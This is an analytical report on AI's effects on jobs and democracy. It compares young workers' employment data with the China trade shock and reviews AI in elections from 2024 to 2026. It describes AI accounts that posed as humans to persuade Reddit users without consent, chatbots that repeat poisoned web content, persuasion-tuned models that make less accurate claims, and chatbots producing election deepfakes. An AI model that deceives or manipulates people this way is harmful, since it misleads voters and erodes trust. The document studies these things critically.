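Even if every announcement were accurate, the total of 142,393 in eleven months would be less than 1% of layoffs, because American employers ordinarily lay off well over 1.5 million people a month. The count also leaves out jobs that employers decide not to fill, which account for almost all of the effect in the Stanford study. The announcements therefore can't serve as an upper or lower limit on the jobs lost to AI.

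### How far the gap is from mass unemployment

About 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs, including part-time work. In the ADP sample, 57% of workers this age were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. The same share nationally would be about 6.8 million people. Growth of 10% would have raised that number to 7.5 million, but an 11% fall reduced it to 6.1 million, about 1.4 million fewer than with that growth.

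This is close to the most that the study could support. It assumes that AI caused the whole gap and that ADP's clients are typical of the country. Weaker assumptions give much smaller figures:

| Assumption | Jobs | Share of labour force |
|---|---|---|
| The full gap applies nationally | 1.4 million | 0.8% |
| Half the gap, as after correcting for education | 0.7 million | 0.4% |
| A sixth of the gap, as in the government survey | 0.2 million | 0.1% |
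| Extra unemployment needed to reach a rate of 10% | 10.1 million | 6% |

Raising unemployment to its 2009 level of 10% would take about seven times the largest estimate, 1.4 million people. Those 1.4 million cannot be added to today's unemployment total, because the official count of 6.9 million already includes any of them who are looking for work.

Many of the young workers missing from AI-exposed jobs are probably working elsewhere. A graduate who can't get a marketing job and works in a restaurant widens the gap in two ways, because she is missing from the exposed jobs and adds to the jobs used for comparison. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%. In the extreme case, where every missing worker took a less exposed job, the gap would represent about 600,000 people doing different work and no loss of employment.

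That would still harm them, and perhaps their employers. People who start their careers in a weak job market tend to earn less for years, and a firm that trains no junior accountants now may have few senior ones in ten years. The study gives moderate support to a link between AI and worse prospects for one age group, but none yet to the mass unemployment that Kasirzadeh and Citrini describe.

### What older data can't show about newer systems

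Most of the evidence describes the effects of AI systems that companies have since replaced, so a finding of no effect in 2024 is weak evidence about 2027. The Danish results cover the first two years after ChatGPT, and Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025. The payroll records run to June 2026, but employers may take years to reorganise around a new tool, so even the most recent months partly reflect decisions about older models.

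The gap grew more slowly as AI systems improved, though it should have widened faster if it depended closely on what AI can do. It reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, a little under half a point a month, and grew by another 4 points in the next 11 months, a little over a third of a point a month. The data don't show whether employers respond slowly to better AI or something else is responsible for much of the gap.

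The gap could also become less useful as a warning. It compares more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, using scores that reflect what people thought AI could do in 2023. If newer systems take over work in jobs with low scores, employment there will fall too, and the gap could shrink while total losses grow.

A better sign of danger would be a fall in the employment of older workers in the same jobs. In June 2026, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in those jobs was still about 10% higher than when ChatGPT came out. If the two most exposed groups contain about two-fifths of all American jobs, they contain roughly 65 million. Losing 19% of those would put about 12 million people out of work and raise unemployment to about 11%, if none of them found other work.

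## The China trade shock: what concentrated job loss did to politics and families

The mass unemployment that Kasirzadeh and Citrini describe has not happened, so nobody can yet observe its effects on politics or family life. The best-measured recent substitute is the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015, and grew fastest after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The United States lost up to 2.4 million jobs to this competition between 1999 and 2011, about 1.5% of the labour force, according to estimates that the Cato Institute cites. The Stanford payroll study could support at most 1.4 million missing jobs for young people because of AI, which is more than half as many in under four years.

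### Comparing places that made different things

In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets, areas within which most people both live and work. Each area's exposure depends on what it made before the imports arrived:

exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the growth in Chinese imports as a percentage of the US market for its goods)

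If Chinese furniture imports grew by 20% of the American market, a town with a tenth of its jobs in furniture and no other exposed industry would score 0.1 × 20 = 2 and fall in the most exposed fifth of areas. A similar town with a hundredth of its jobs in furniture would score 0.2 and fall in the least exposed fifth. The economists then compared how employment and incomes changed in places with high and low scores.

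Imports might also rise because American factories were already failing. To account for this, the economists used the growth of Chinese exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. A badly run factory in North Carolina can't explain why Australians also bought more Chinese furniture, so the growth common to all these countries mostly reflects changes in China. The results would still be misleading if something like new machinery affected the same industries in every rich country at once, so the economists also adjusted for how much of each area's work was routine.

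The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, argues that such studies show how some places fared relative to others, not what trade did to the whole country, and thinks readers have widely misunderstood this. The objection is correct, and Autor and his co-authors make the same distinction. Cheaper goods benefit shoppers everywhere, so comparing one town with another doesn't capture that gain.

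### Jobs that did not come back

In areas with average exposure, import competition from China removed 1.54 manufacturing jobs for every 100 working-age residents between 2000 and 2019, or 55% of the total fall in manufacturing jobs per working-age resident. Most of this loss, 86%, remained as lower overall employment. An area with average exposure and 100,000 working-age residents would therefore have about 1,540 fewer factory jobs and about 1,320 fewer jobs in total.

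Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but its effect on factory employment kept growing for years, and the damage was still visible in 2019. Autor and colleagues found some support for two explanations. Growing industries wanted to hire graduates, and exposed towns had few of them. Many of these towns also relied on a handful of industries, and when a dominant one shrinks, its suppliers lose customers and new firms have less reason to open there. This second explanation is a feedback loop like those in the collapse argument, but it operates only within the local economy. Coal towns also suffered lasting losses, with employment still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

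Trade with China probably brought a small gain to the United States as a whole. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects* estimates that 6.3% of Americans lost real income, even after accounting for cheaper goods. That is about 20 million people, who lived mostly in places whose losses barely show up in national figures.

### From lost jobs to divided politics

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to politics in *Importing Political Polarization?*. Between 2004 and 2016, television news viewers in more exposed areas moved towards Fox News, the largest conservative channel. Campaign donations in those areas came increasingly from the left and the right rather than from moderates. In every congressional election from 2010 to 2016, more exposed districts were more likely to elect a Republican, usually a conservative one.

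Trade-exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both. The researchers warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of chance findings, and they describe their evidence overall as "strong though not definitive".

The trade shock had only a slight effect on the Republican share of the congressional vote, and in some years the effect was negative. Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few extra votes can win a seat, while Democrats gained them in districts that were already safe. Trade was also only one influence on a political division that had been widening since the late 1970s. The share of Americans with mostly centrist opinions fell nationally from 48.7% in 2004 to 37.6% in 2015, but the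 study does not attribute all of the decline to trade with China.

Research on robots has found similar political effects. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in places more exposed to industrial robots, and Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that exposed workers in western Europe were more likely to support the radical right. Studies of trade in Europe, reviewed by Autor and colleagues, found that the far right gained more in French and German regions that faced more competition from low-wage countries, and that British regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more strongly for Brexit.

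Some of these results sound larger than they are, because a weak influence can decide a close election. Autor's team calculated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have chosen Hillary Clinton in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Frey's team reached the same conclusion about robots. Both could be right, because Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes out of almost 14 million, and about one voter in 350 changing sides would have reversed the result.

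Job losses may push voters apart by increasing competition for money. Exposed areas collect less tax while more residents need help, and voters may back whichever party they expect to favour people like themselves. Another possible explanation is that hardship strengthens loyalty to an ethnic or national group. In a model by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini, people who lose from globalisation start to see politics as a conflict over culture instead of class, and then ask for less redistribution. This would explain how job loss could weaken support for the policies that would remedy it. Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on this step but provides little support for it. The election results fit both explanations, and the researchers could not distinguish between them.

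### Marriage, births and deaths

Families are institutions too, since people rely on them for care and money. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) studied marriage, births and children's living conditions between 1990 and 2014. Some industries that competed with China employed mostly men and others mostly women, so the researchers could examine what happened when young men's earnings fell relative to young women's.

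In places that lost many jobs to Chinese imports, fewer people married and fewer children were born. A larger share of mothers were unmarried, and more children lived in poor households headed by one adult. More young men were idle, and more died early. The researchers think marriage fell partly because men without steady pay had less to offer households in which they were expected to be the main earners.

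This explanation may not carry over to AI. Women do most clerical work, which is among the work most exposed to AI. If AI reduced women's earnings relative to men's, its effect on marriage could be weaker than the trade shock's, or even the opposite.

In 2000 Congress made China's low tariff rates permanent. They had depended on a yearly renewal, without which average tariffs would have jumped from about 4% to about 37%. That threat had discouraged companies from relying on Chinese suppliers, most of all in industries whose tariffs would have risen furthest. Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, found that after the change, fatal drug overdoses rose more in areas where these industries were concentrated, specifically among white people. Neither earlier trends in death rates nor state opioid laws explained the result.

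Job loss did not raise deaths from every cause. Pierce and Schott's 2016 draft, which emphasised suicide and related causes of death, also found fewer fatal heart attacks in the more exposed counties. The overdoses also depended on a supply of drugs. France and Germany lost factory jobs to foreign competition without an overdose epidemic on the American scale. In the United States, a collapsing job market and easily available opioids probably did more harm together than either would have done alone. This is a plausible example of compounding, although opioids have nothing to do with AI.

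### What held, and which brakes failed

None of this came close to societal collapse. American output grew by more than 40% between 2000 and 2019, and by the end of that period national unemployment was at its lowest in half a century. The country held federal elections every two years, and control of Congress and the presidency changed hands. Courts and hospitals stayed open. Rioters did interrupt the confirmation of the 2020 election result for several hours, but the trade studies cannot establish how much factory job losses contributed.

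Economists expected displaced workers to leave the exposed towns for places with more jobs, but only immigrants and American-born people aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers. Bertrand (2021), an economist commenting on the persistence study, also stressed that this migration broadly failed to occur. Other local employers did not absorb the workers either.

Government aid replaced very little of the lost income. Most of the extra aid came through Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve retired and disabled people and do little for a 40-year-old who wants another job. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers displaced by imports, reached few of those workers.

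Still, Social Security and Medicare kept paying for pensions and health care in towns that had lost part of their own tax base, because workers across the country funded them. Both programmes depend heavily on payroll taxes, so they would be under much more strain if jobs disappeared in most places at once.

The case also allows a rough check on whether the loop closed. Anger about trade helped bring about the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, working with Anne Beck, later found that these tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected, while retaliation by other countries eliminated jobs, mainly in farming. Protected areas moved towards the Republicans anyway. Job loss had therefore changed politics, which led to some further job loss, which is consistent with the argument. But the new losses were small beside the original ones, so this loop had a gain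 far below 1.

### Why office workers might fare differently

AI threatens different places from the ones Chinese imports hit. According to Brookings, 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, including New York, San Francisco and the county around Seattle. Workers there are more likely to have degrees and savings, and graduates vote at higher rates than other people. The local economies are also more varied than a furniture town's.

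Japanese exports of cars and other durable goods surged between 1975 and 1985, and the American areas most exposed to them had high incomes, many graduates and many patents. Studies cited in the persistence paper found no effect of that surge on overall local employment. The later surge in Chinese exports hit poorer places with fewer graduates, and the damage lasted. This contrast suggests that richer places with more graduates cope better, and it is evidence against expecting San Francisco to decline as furniture towns did.

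This evidence is weaker if AI can do much of the work that graduates would switch to. An engineer who lost her job to Japanese competition in 1982 could look for work in software or finance, both of which are now exposed to AI. Moving for work, which already worked poorly as a remedy in the 2000s, helps only if jobs are plentiful elsewhere.

The trade shock removed about 200,000 jobs a year on average, while Citrini's scenario requires roughly 10 million more unemployed people in under two years, about thirty times that pace. Faster losses would leave less time to retrain or relocate, but they would also be much harder for national politicians to ignore. The displaced factory workers were a small minority concentrated in particular towns, which may be one reason they got so little help. When the pandemic put people out of work almost everywhere, Congress acted within weeks. A slow loss of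 office jobs could therefore do more lasting political damage than a sudden one, even if fewer people lost work.

### How AI is changing political attitudes

Fear of losing work may affect politics before the losses occur. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that, in experiments in the United States and Britain, people who were told that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions. The researchers think that explaining that AI's future is not fixed could counteract the effect. The experiments support a direct link from beliefs about AI to distrust, but people answered minutes after reading the claim, so the effect may not last, and reporting lower trust in a survey is much less serious than refusing to obey a court.

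Studies disagree on how people exposed to AI vote. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* uses surveys from 26 European countries and finds that people in exposed occupations are more likely to support the radical right. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers western Europe, finds that exposed workers support the populist right, the left and redistribution less, and the mainstream right more. The first study uses survey rounds that ended in 2022, before ChatGPT, so it can hardly show a reaction to chatbots. It also measures exposure using patents, and different measures identify different jobs as exposed. In both studies, exposure is correlated with education and pay, which also affect voting.

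The political response may also depend on the type of worker. In its UK sample of about 1,500 people, *What is Work For?* found that older workers who valued the social side of their jobs and feared that AI would replace them were somewhat more in favour of redistribution. If that held more widely, displaced office workers might demand the redistribution that Gennaioli and Tabellini expect displaced factory workers to stop supporting. However, one subgroup in one country is too little evidence to rely on.

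### The November 2026 midterms

AI became a prominent issue in the American midterm elections, mostly because of data centres. They were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including an outright ban in Ohio, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

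The same researchers had surveyed 1,000 adults in August and asked opponents of data centres to explain their opposition in their own words. Of the respondents, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its makers, and 10% utility bills. Lost jobs were not among the main reasons they report, though some politicians did raise them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that after the Democrats' victory, the Texas congressman Greg Casar called on the new House majority to protect "Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires".

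Opposition to data centres was more bipartisan than the reaction to Chinese imports. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed having one in their community. Opponents still preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%, even after the researchers adjusted for party and ideology. So far, many Republican candidates have responded by distancing themselves from unrestricted construction, a sign that voters in both parties are pushing politicians in the same direction. The issue could still become another partisan dispute.

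The public was hostile to AI well before any mass unemployment. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First, which favours stricter regulation and is backed by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Its rival Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, many of them in safe seats. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority of senators can block a law that most voters want.

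## AI in elections from 2024 to the 2026 US midterms

Candidates in the 2026 midterms argued about AI, and many also used it in their campaigns. Their fabricated videos fall under the misinformation part of the collapse argument. The fear is that such fakes, together with persuasive chatbots, will leave voters unable to base their choices on facts. That would weaken a check on all the other harms, because people who have lost jobs or public services can normally vote for someone who promises to restore them. Elections are also a fairly good test of this fear, because they end in a count and researchers have been searching them for AI-made material since 2024.

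### The forecasts for 2024 and what reviewers found

Almost two billion people were due to vote in 2024. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said AI was amplifying it. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that the coming US election was called the "first AI election". Also in January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. The voice was a deepfake, an AI fabrication in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not.

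Later reviews found that AI had much less effect than forecast. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told a committee of British MPs that his team had found no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods meaningfully affected any result in 2024. Politicians and influencers had produced far more of the misleading material through ordinary false statements, and people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the team found far more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign than elsewhere, but still only a moderate amount.

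The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in Wired magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. Their article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reports that half of the cases involved no attempt to deceive. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the other 39 cases. An impersonator could have recorded the Biden call. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In the US campaign, the News Literacy Project counted seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-made ones.

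Journalists built the Wired database, so it contains only fakes that somebody noticed. The lack of conclusive evidence also does not rule out an effect on election results, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. A deepfake could decide a race as close as the 2016 US presidential election without any poll detecting it. The reviews are still strong evidence against the large, visible disruption that the forecasts described.

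### Romania and the elections of 2025

Romania, at the end of 2024, came closer than any other country to having an election wrecked by online activity. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election after a surge on TikTok. The government released intelligence documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become active shortly before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the round, and voters elected the centrist Nicușor Dan in a rerun the following May.

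The documents did not show that AI ran the accounts or how many votes the accounts changed, so the case is poor evidence about AI. It is better evidence about institutions. Suspicion of online manipulation was enough for a court to cancel a national vote, which did serious damage, but the country held another within six months and the result stood.

*From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes three uses of AI in 2025 elections: financial scams, attempts to keep voters at home, and fakes that were harder to debunk. For example, days before Ireland's presidential election in October, a fabricated news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with more than 60% of the vote.

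Stockwell's "poisoned chatbots" repeat false articles that someone has spread across the web for them to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Russian network in a third of its tests. A later academic audit found a rate of about 5%, mostly on obscure topics where the chatbots could find few reliable articles. The difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on what the testers ask.

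### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns had been wary of using AI because they expected the press and the public to object, according to a November 2025 study that PolitiFact cites. That caution did not last. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle. Its running totals for 2026 come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*:

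| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | nearly 300 | over $187 million |

The group's staff find AI ads by looking for AI labels, following news reports and watching ads, so they certainly miss some. Even so, AI ads were a small part of the campaign. In the two weeks to 11 October alone, advertisers spent about $196 million on the Senate races in Ohio and Texas, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

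Over 90% of the AI spending supported Republicans, and most of the ads had no label. Two videos showed Democrats who went on to win. One had Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and the other had James Talarico, who was running in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) bases its conclusion on the opinions of campaign strategists, who thought many of the ads were too absurd to work. They may be right, but the election results can't confirm it. The Democrats won a landslide that polls had predicted, so most of the AI money backed candidates who would probably have lost anyway. It would be just as easy to conclude that the ads worked from the Republican primary in Texas, which Ken Paxton won after an ad supporting him showed his rival,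 Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Testing the ads' effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them.

Chatbots also gave voters some wrong information, though only about 8% of American adults consulted one about the election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that in tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate, but less accurate in Spanish. If everyone who consulted a chatbot had asked one such question, between one and two million people would have received a wrong answer.

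Researchers at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, found that chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines and mass fraud, but most could not recognise AI-made images, even ones they had produced themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

### Why more falsehood need not mean more belief

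AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but producing them was rarely the hard part of influencing an election. Voters have to see a falsehood, believe it and change their vote because of it. Suppose a fabricated video reaches a million voters, of whom 900,000 already support the side it helps and 80,000 firmly oppose it. That leaves 20,000 who might be persuaded. If the video changes the vote of one in 50 of them, that side gains 400 votes. Ten more videos would compete for the same people's attention and mostly reach the same 900,000 supporters.

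Exposure to false news is highly concentrated. In a study of Twitter during the 2016 campaign, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to demand. They argue that people look for stories that fit what they already think, and that partisans will share a crude fake if they like its message, so a more realistic one adds little. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also concludes that forecasters overestimated AI's influence on results.

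*Generative Propaganda* (2025) is based on interviews with people who make AI-generated propaganda and people who fight it. It found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because a hidden fake could bring lawsuits or embarrassment. Whether the material spreads depends largely on its social setting.

This reassurance has gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan limit their argument mostly to close races in polarised countries, where voters already hear plenty from both sides. In a local election, people may know little about the candidates, and fewer fact-checkers are watching. Advertisers can also buy attention, as the midterm campaigns did. A trusted source can pass on a falsehood without knowing it. Ahmed reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to write news stories under the names of seven invented reporters, and that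 real outlets published them. A newspaper with few editors is presumably easier to fool. Most of the stories, though, concerned relations between the United States and Iran and had little to do with the midterms.

### Chatbots that change political views

The argument from demand is about messages sent to many people at once. A chatbot can instead answer one person's objections, and there is much stronger evidence that this changes minds than that deepfakes do.

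Two large studies appeared in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. For the *Nature* study, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election, randomly assigning each person one that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift was about four times the effect earlier studies had found for video ads. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

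The *Science* study, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues, rather than candidates, with nearly 77,000 British adults. A conversation changed people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the change remained a month later. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to half, while tailoring the arguments to the person's own characteristics added less than one percentage point. The methods that made the models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate, because they worked by getting the models to make more factual claims.

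*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living, which neither of the other studies did. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

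| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift against control | AI's extra shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours' practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 8 more hours studying the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

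None of the 275 people tested was reliably better than the AI, although the debaters had chosen the proposals they expected to argue best and the top performers earned prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, but a real campaign would not impose that limit. The effect also extended beyond opinions to donations. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

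### From a paid conversation to a campaign

Researchers paid people to take part in these experiments and to answer questions before and after. A campaign has to persuade voters to start the conversation and stay in it, and some of the effect will have worn off by polling day. As a rough calculation, if a campaign invited a million of its opponent's supporters to chat and 2% had a full conversation, it would reach 20,000 people. Assuming the 3.9-point shift means 3.9% of them change their vote is generous, because a slightly warmer view of a candidate often doesn't change how someone votes. Even so, the campaign would gain only 780 votes, or about 310 if 40% of the effect lasted until the election.

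If all one million had the conversation, the same calculation would leave about 15,600 votes, more than Trump's 2016 margin in Michigan of about 10,700. So the danger depends less on how persuasive the AI is than on how many people will talk politics with it. So far that number looks small. Bode and Groome report that Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that political questions made up 5% to 18% of the queries in his two collections of chatbot conversations, and that users asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to support.

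In future, campaigns may not have to invite people to talk to a chatbot. A popular assistant that leaned slightly towards one party would reach people who had opened it for other reasons. This seems a more serious possibility than a campaign's own chatbot, though none of the experiments tests it directly.

The participants also heard only one persuader, whereas in a real race each side can use AI, and the effects may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that the side with the better system could win instead. AI persuasion can also be beneficial. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. If enough people used AI this way, it could help curb false beliefs.

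### Real recordings dismissed as fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit dishonest people gain once the public knows fakes are common. For example, a politician caught on tape can claim the recording was made with AI. In August 2024, Trump said AI had produced a photograph of the crowd at a Harris rally near Detroit, although thousands of people had been there and reporters had filmed them.

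Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran the best test of whether politicians benefit from calling true stories false, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. Claiming that the story was false won back more support than apologising or staying silent. This worked across party lines against written reports but largely failed against video. It did not reduce general trust in the media.

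That last result counts against the broader fear that each false denial erodes trust in general. But the experiments took place before realistic AI video was cheap and familiar, so false denials of real videos may work better now. The same doubt can also harm innocent people. Stockwell told the MPs that during the 2024 British election, people online decided a real parliamentary candidate was AI-generated because his photograph looked edited, and he received abuse for it.

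### Networks of AI accounts

Governments and political groups have run fake social media accounts for years, usually with staff or simple software that repeated the same message. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) describes a newer type in which AI gives each account its own personality, follows the conversation and imitates human habits. One operator could use these accounts to pose as a crowd of unconnected people.

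From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts posed as people with relevant personal experience, such as a trauma counsellor. Over four months the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and received over 100 acknowledgements that they had changed someone's mind. The forum's users had not consented to the experiment and learned of it only when the researchers told the moderators. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The experiment shows that AI accounts can persuade people while passing as human, but the forum's users had asked to be persuaded, which isn't typical of politics.

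Known operations around the midterms did worse, according to CNA. The analysis firm Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that they got most of their attention from their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, used more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts and more than 1,000 bots in a campaign aimed at the United States, Israel and the coming French elections. Posting at high volume has rarely produced influence. A study of Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to them, and found no effect on attitudes or voting. CREST's *Disinformation* also describes Americans' direct exposure to influence operations as tiny.

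These reports cover only detected operations. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that others may come to light much later or never. The US government cut back its election protection teams in 2025, and several social media companies have reduced the staff who look for fake accounts, though AI companies have set up their own election units.

### Election results and public trust

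Researchers have not traced the result of any election since 2024 to AI. But they have shown that chatbots can change political views under favourable conditions, and an effect too small to detect could have decided a very close race. The claim that AI has wrecked democratic choice conflicts with the midterms, in which voters removed a House majority despite many fakes, most of which supported that majority.

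Many researchers now worry more about trust. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is the slow erosion of people's "trust in institutions", which election results cannot show. In a survey by the University of California, San Diego, 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, KPBS reports. That figure measures worry about other people being fooled and gives little indication of whether respondents would reject an election result.

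The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* raises the possibility that alarm about AI and elections could itself lower trust in democracy. An American experiment by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch gives this some support. People in the study became less satisfied with democracy after reading indiscriminate warnings about disinformation.

The most direct measure of trust in elections rose during the "first AI election". After the 2024 vote, 88% of American voters told Pew Research Center that the election had been run well, up from 59% in 2020. Almost all of the rise came from Trump's voters, among whom the figure went from 21% when he lost to 93% when he won. Harris's voters were somewhat less satisfied than Biden's had been, at 84% against 94%. Any effect of AI on trust would be hard to detect among swings of that size, which follow from who won and from what the losing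 candidate told his supporters.

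## Hartzog and Silbey on courts, universities and the press

Answers to surveys about elections depend heavily on who won, so they are a poor guide to slow damage. Courts, universities and newspapers may be better places to look, because AI is already changing how people work in them. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). They posted the paper on SSRN, an online archive for academic work, in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026 for the *UC Law Journal*.

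The paper grew from 40 pages in its January draft to 44. In the abstract, Hartzog and Silbey changed "universities" to "higher education" and the "superpower" of institutions to "power", and distinguished institutions more clearly from the organisations that belong to them. They kept the claim that AI systems are built in ways that degrade civic institutions and are likely to destroy them.

### AI working as designed

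For Hartzog and Silbey, an institution is the set of norms and values that people share in a field such as medicine or journalism. Hospitals and newspapers are organisations, which put those norms into practice. Journalism as an institution is committed to telling the truth, so a newspaper checks facts and prints corrections, and loses its standing if it stops doing so. Institutions also need expertise, some independence, and a hierarchy that makes clear who is responsible for a decision. They can change and survive, as the March of Dimes did when this American charity, set up to cure polio, turned to birth defects and premature births after the vaccine succeeded.

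Hartzog and Silbey's argument relies on the idea of an affordance, a use that an object's design invites. A coffee mug, for example, invites people to lift it to their mouths. They argue that AI invites people to hand over tasks, accept decisions without reasons, and consult a machine when they would once have asked a colleague. On this view, the harm comes from AI working as intended, a point Hendrix (2026) emphasises when introducing an interview with the two professors in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop needing people, whereas Hartzog and Silbey worry mostly about what happens to the people who still work in them.

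The AI researcher Gary Marcus praised the paper but wanted "Generative" in its title, because he thinks the critique applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI (Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*). The title stayed the same, which is defensible because the paper also covers facial recognition and software that makes decisions automatically.

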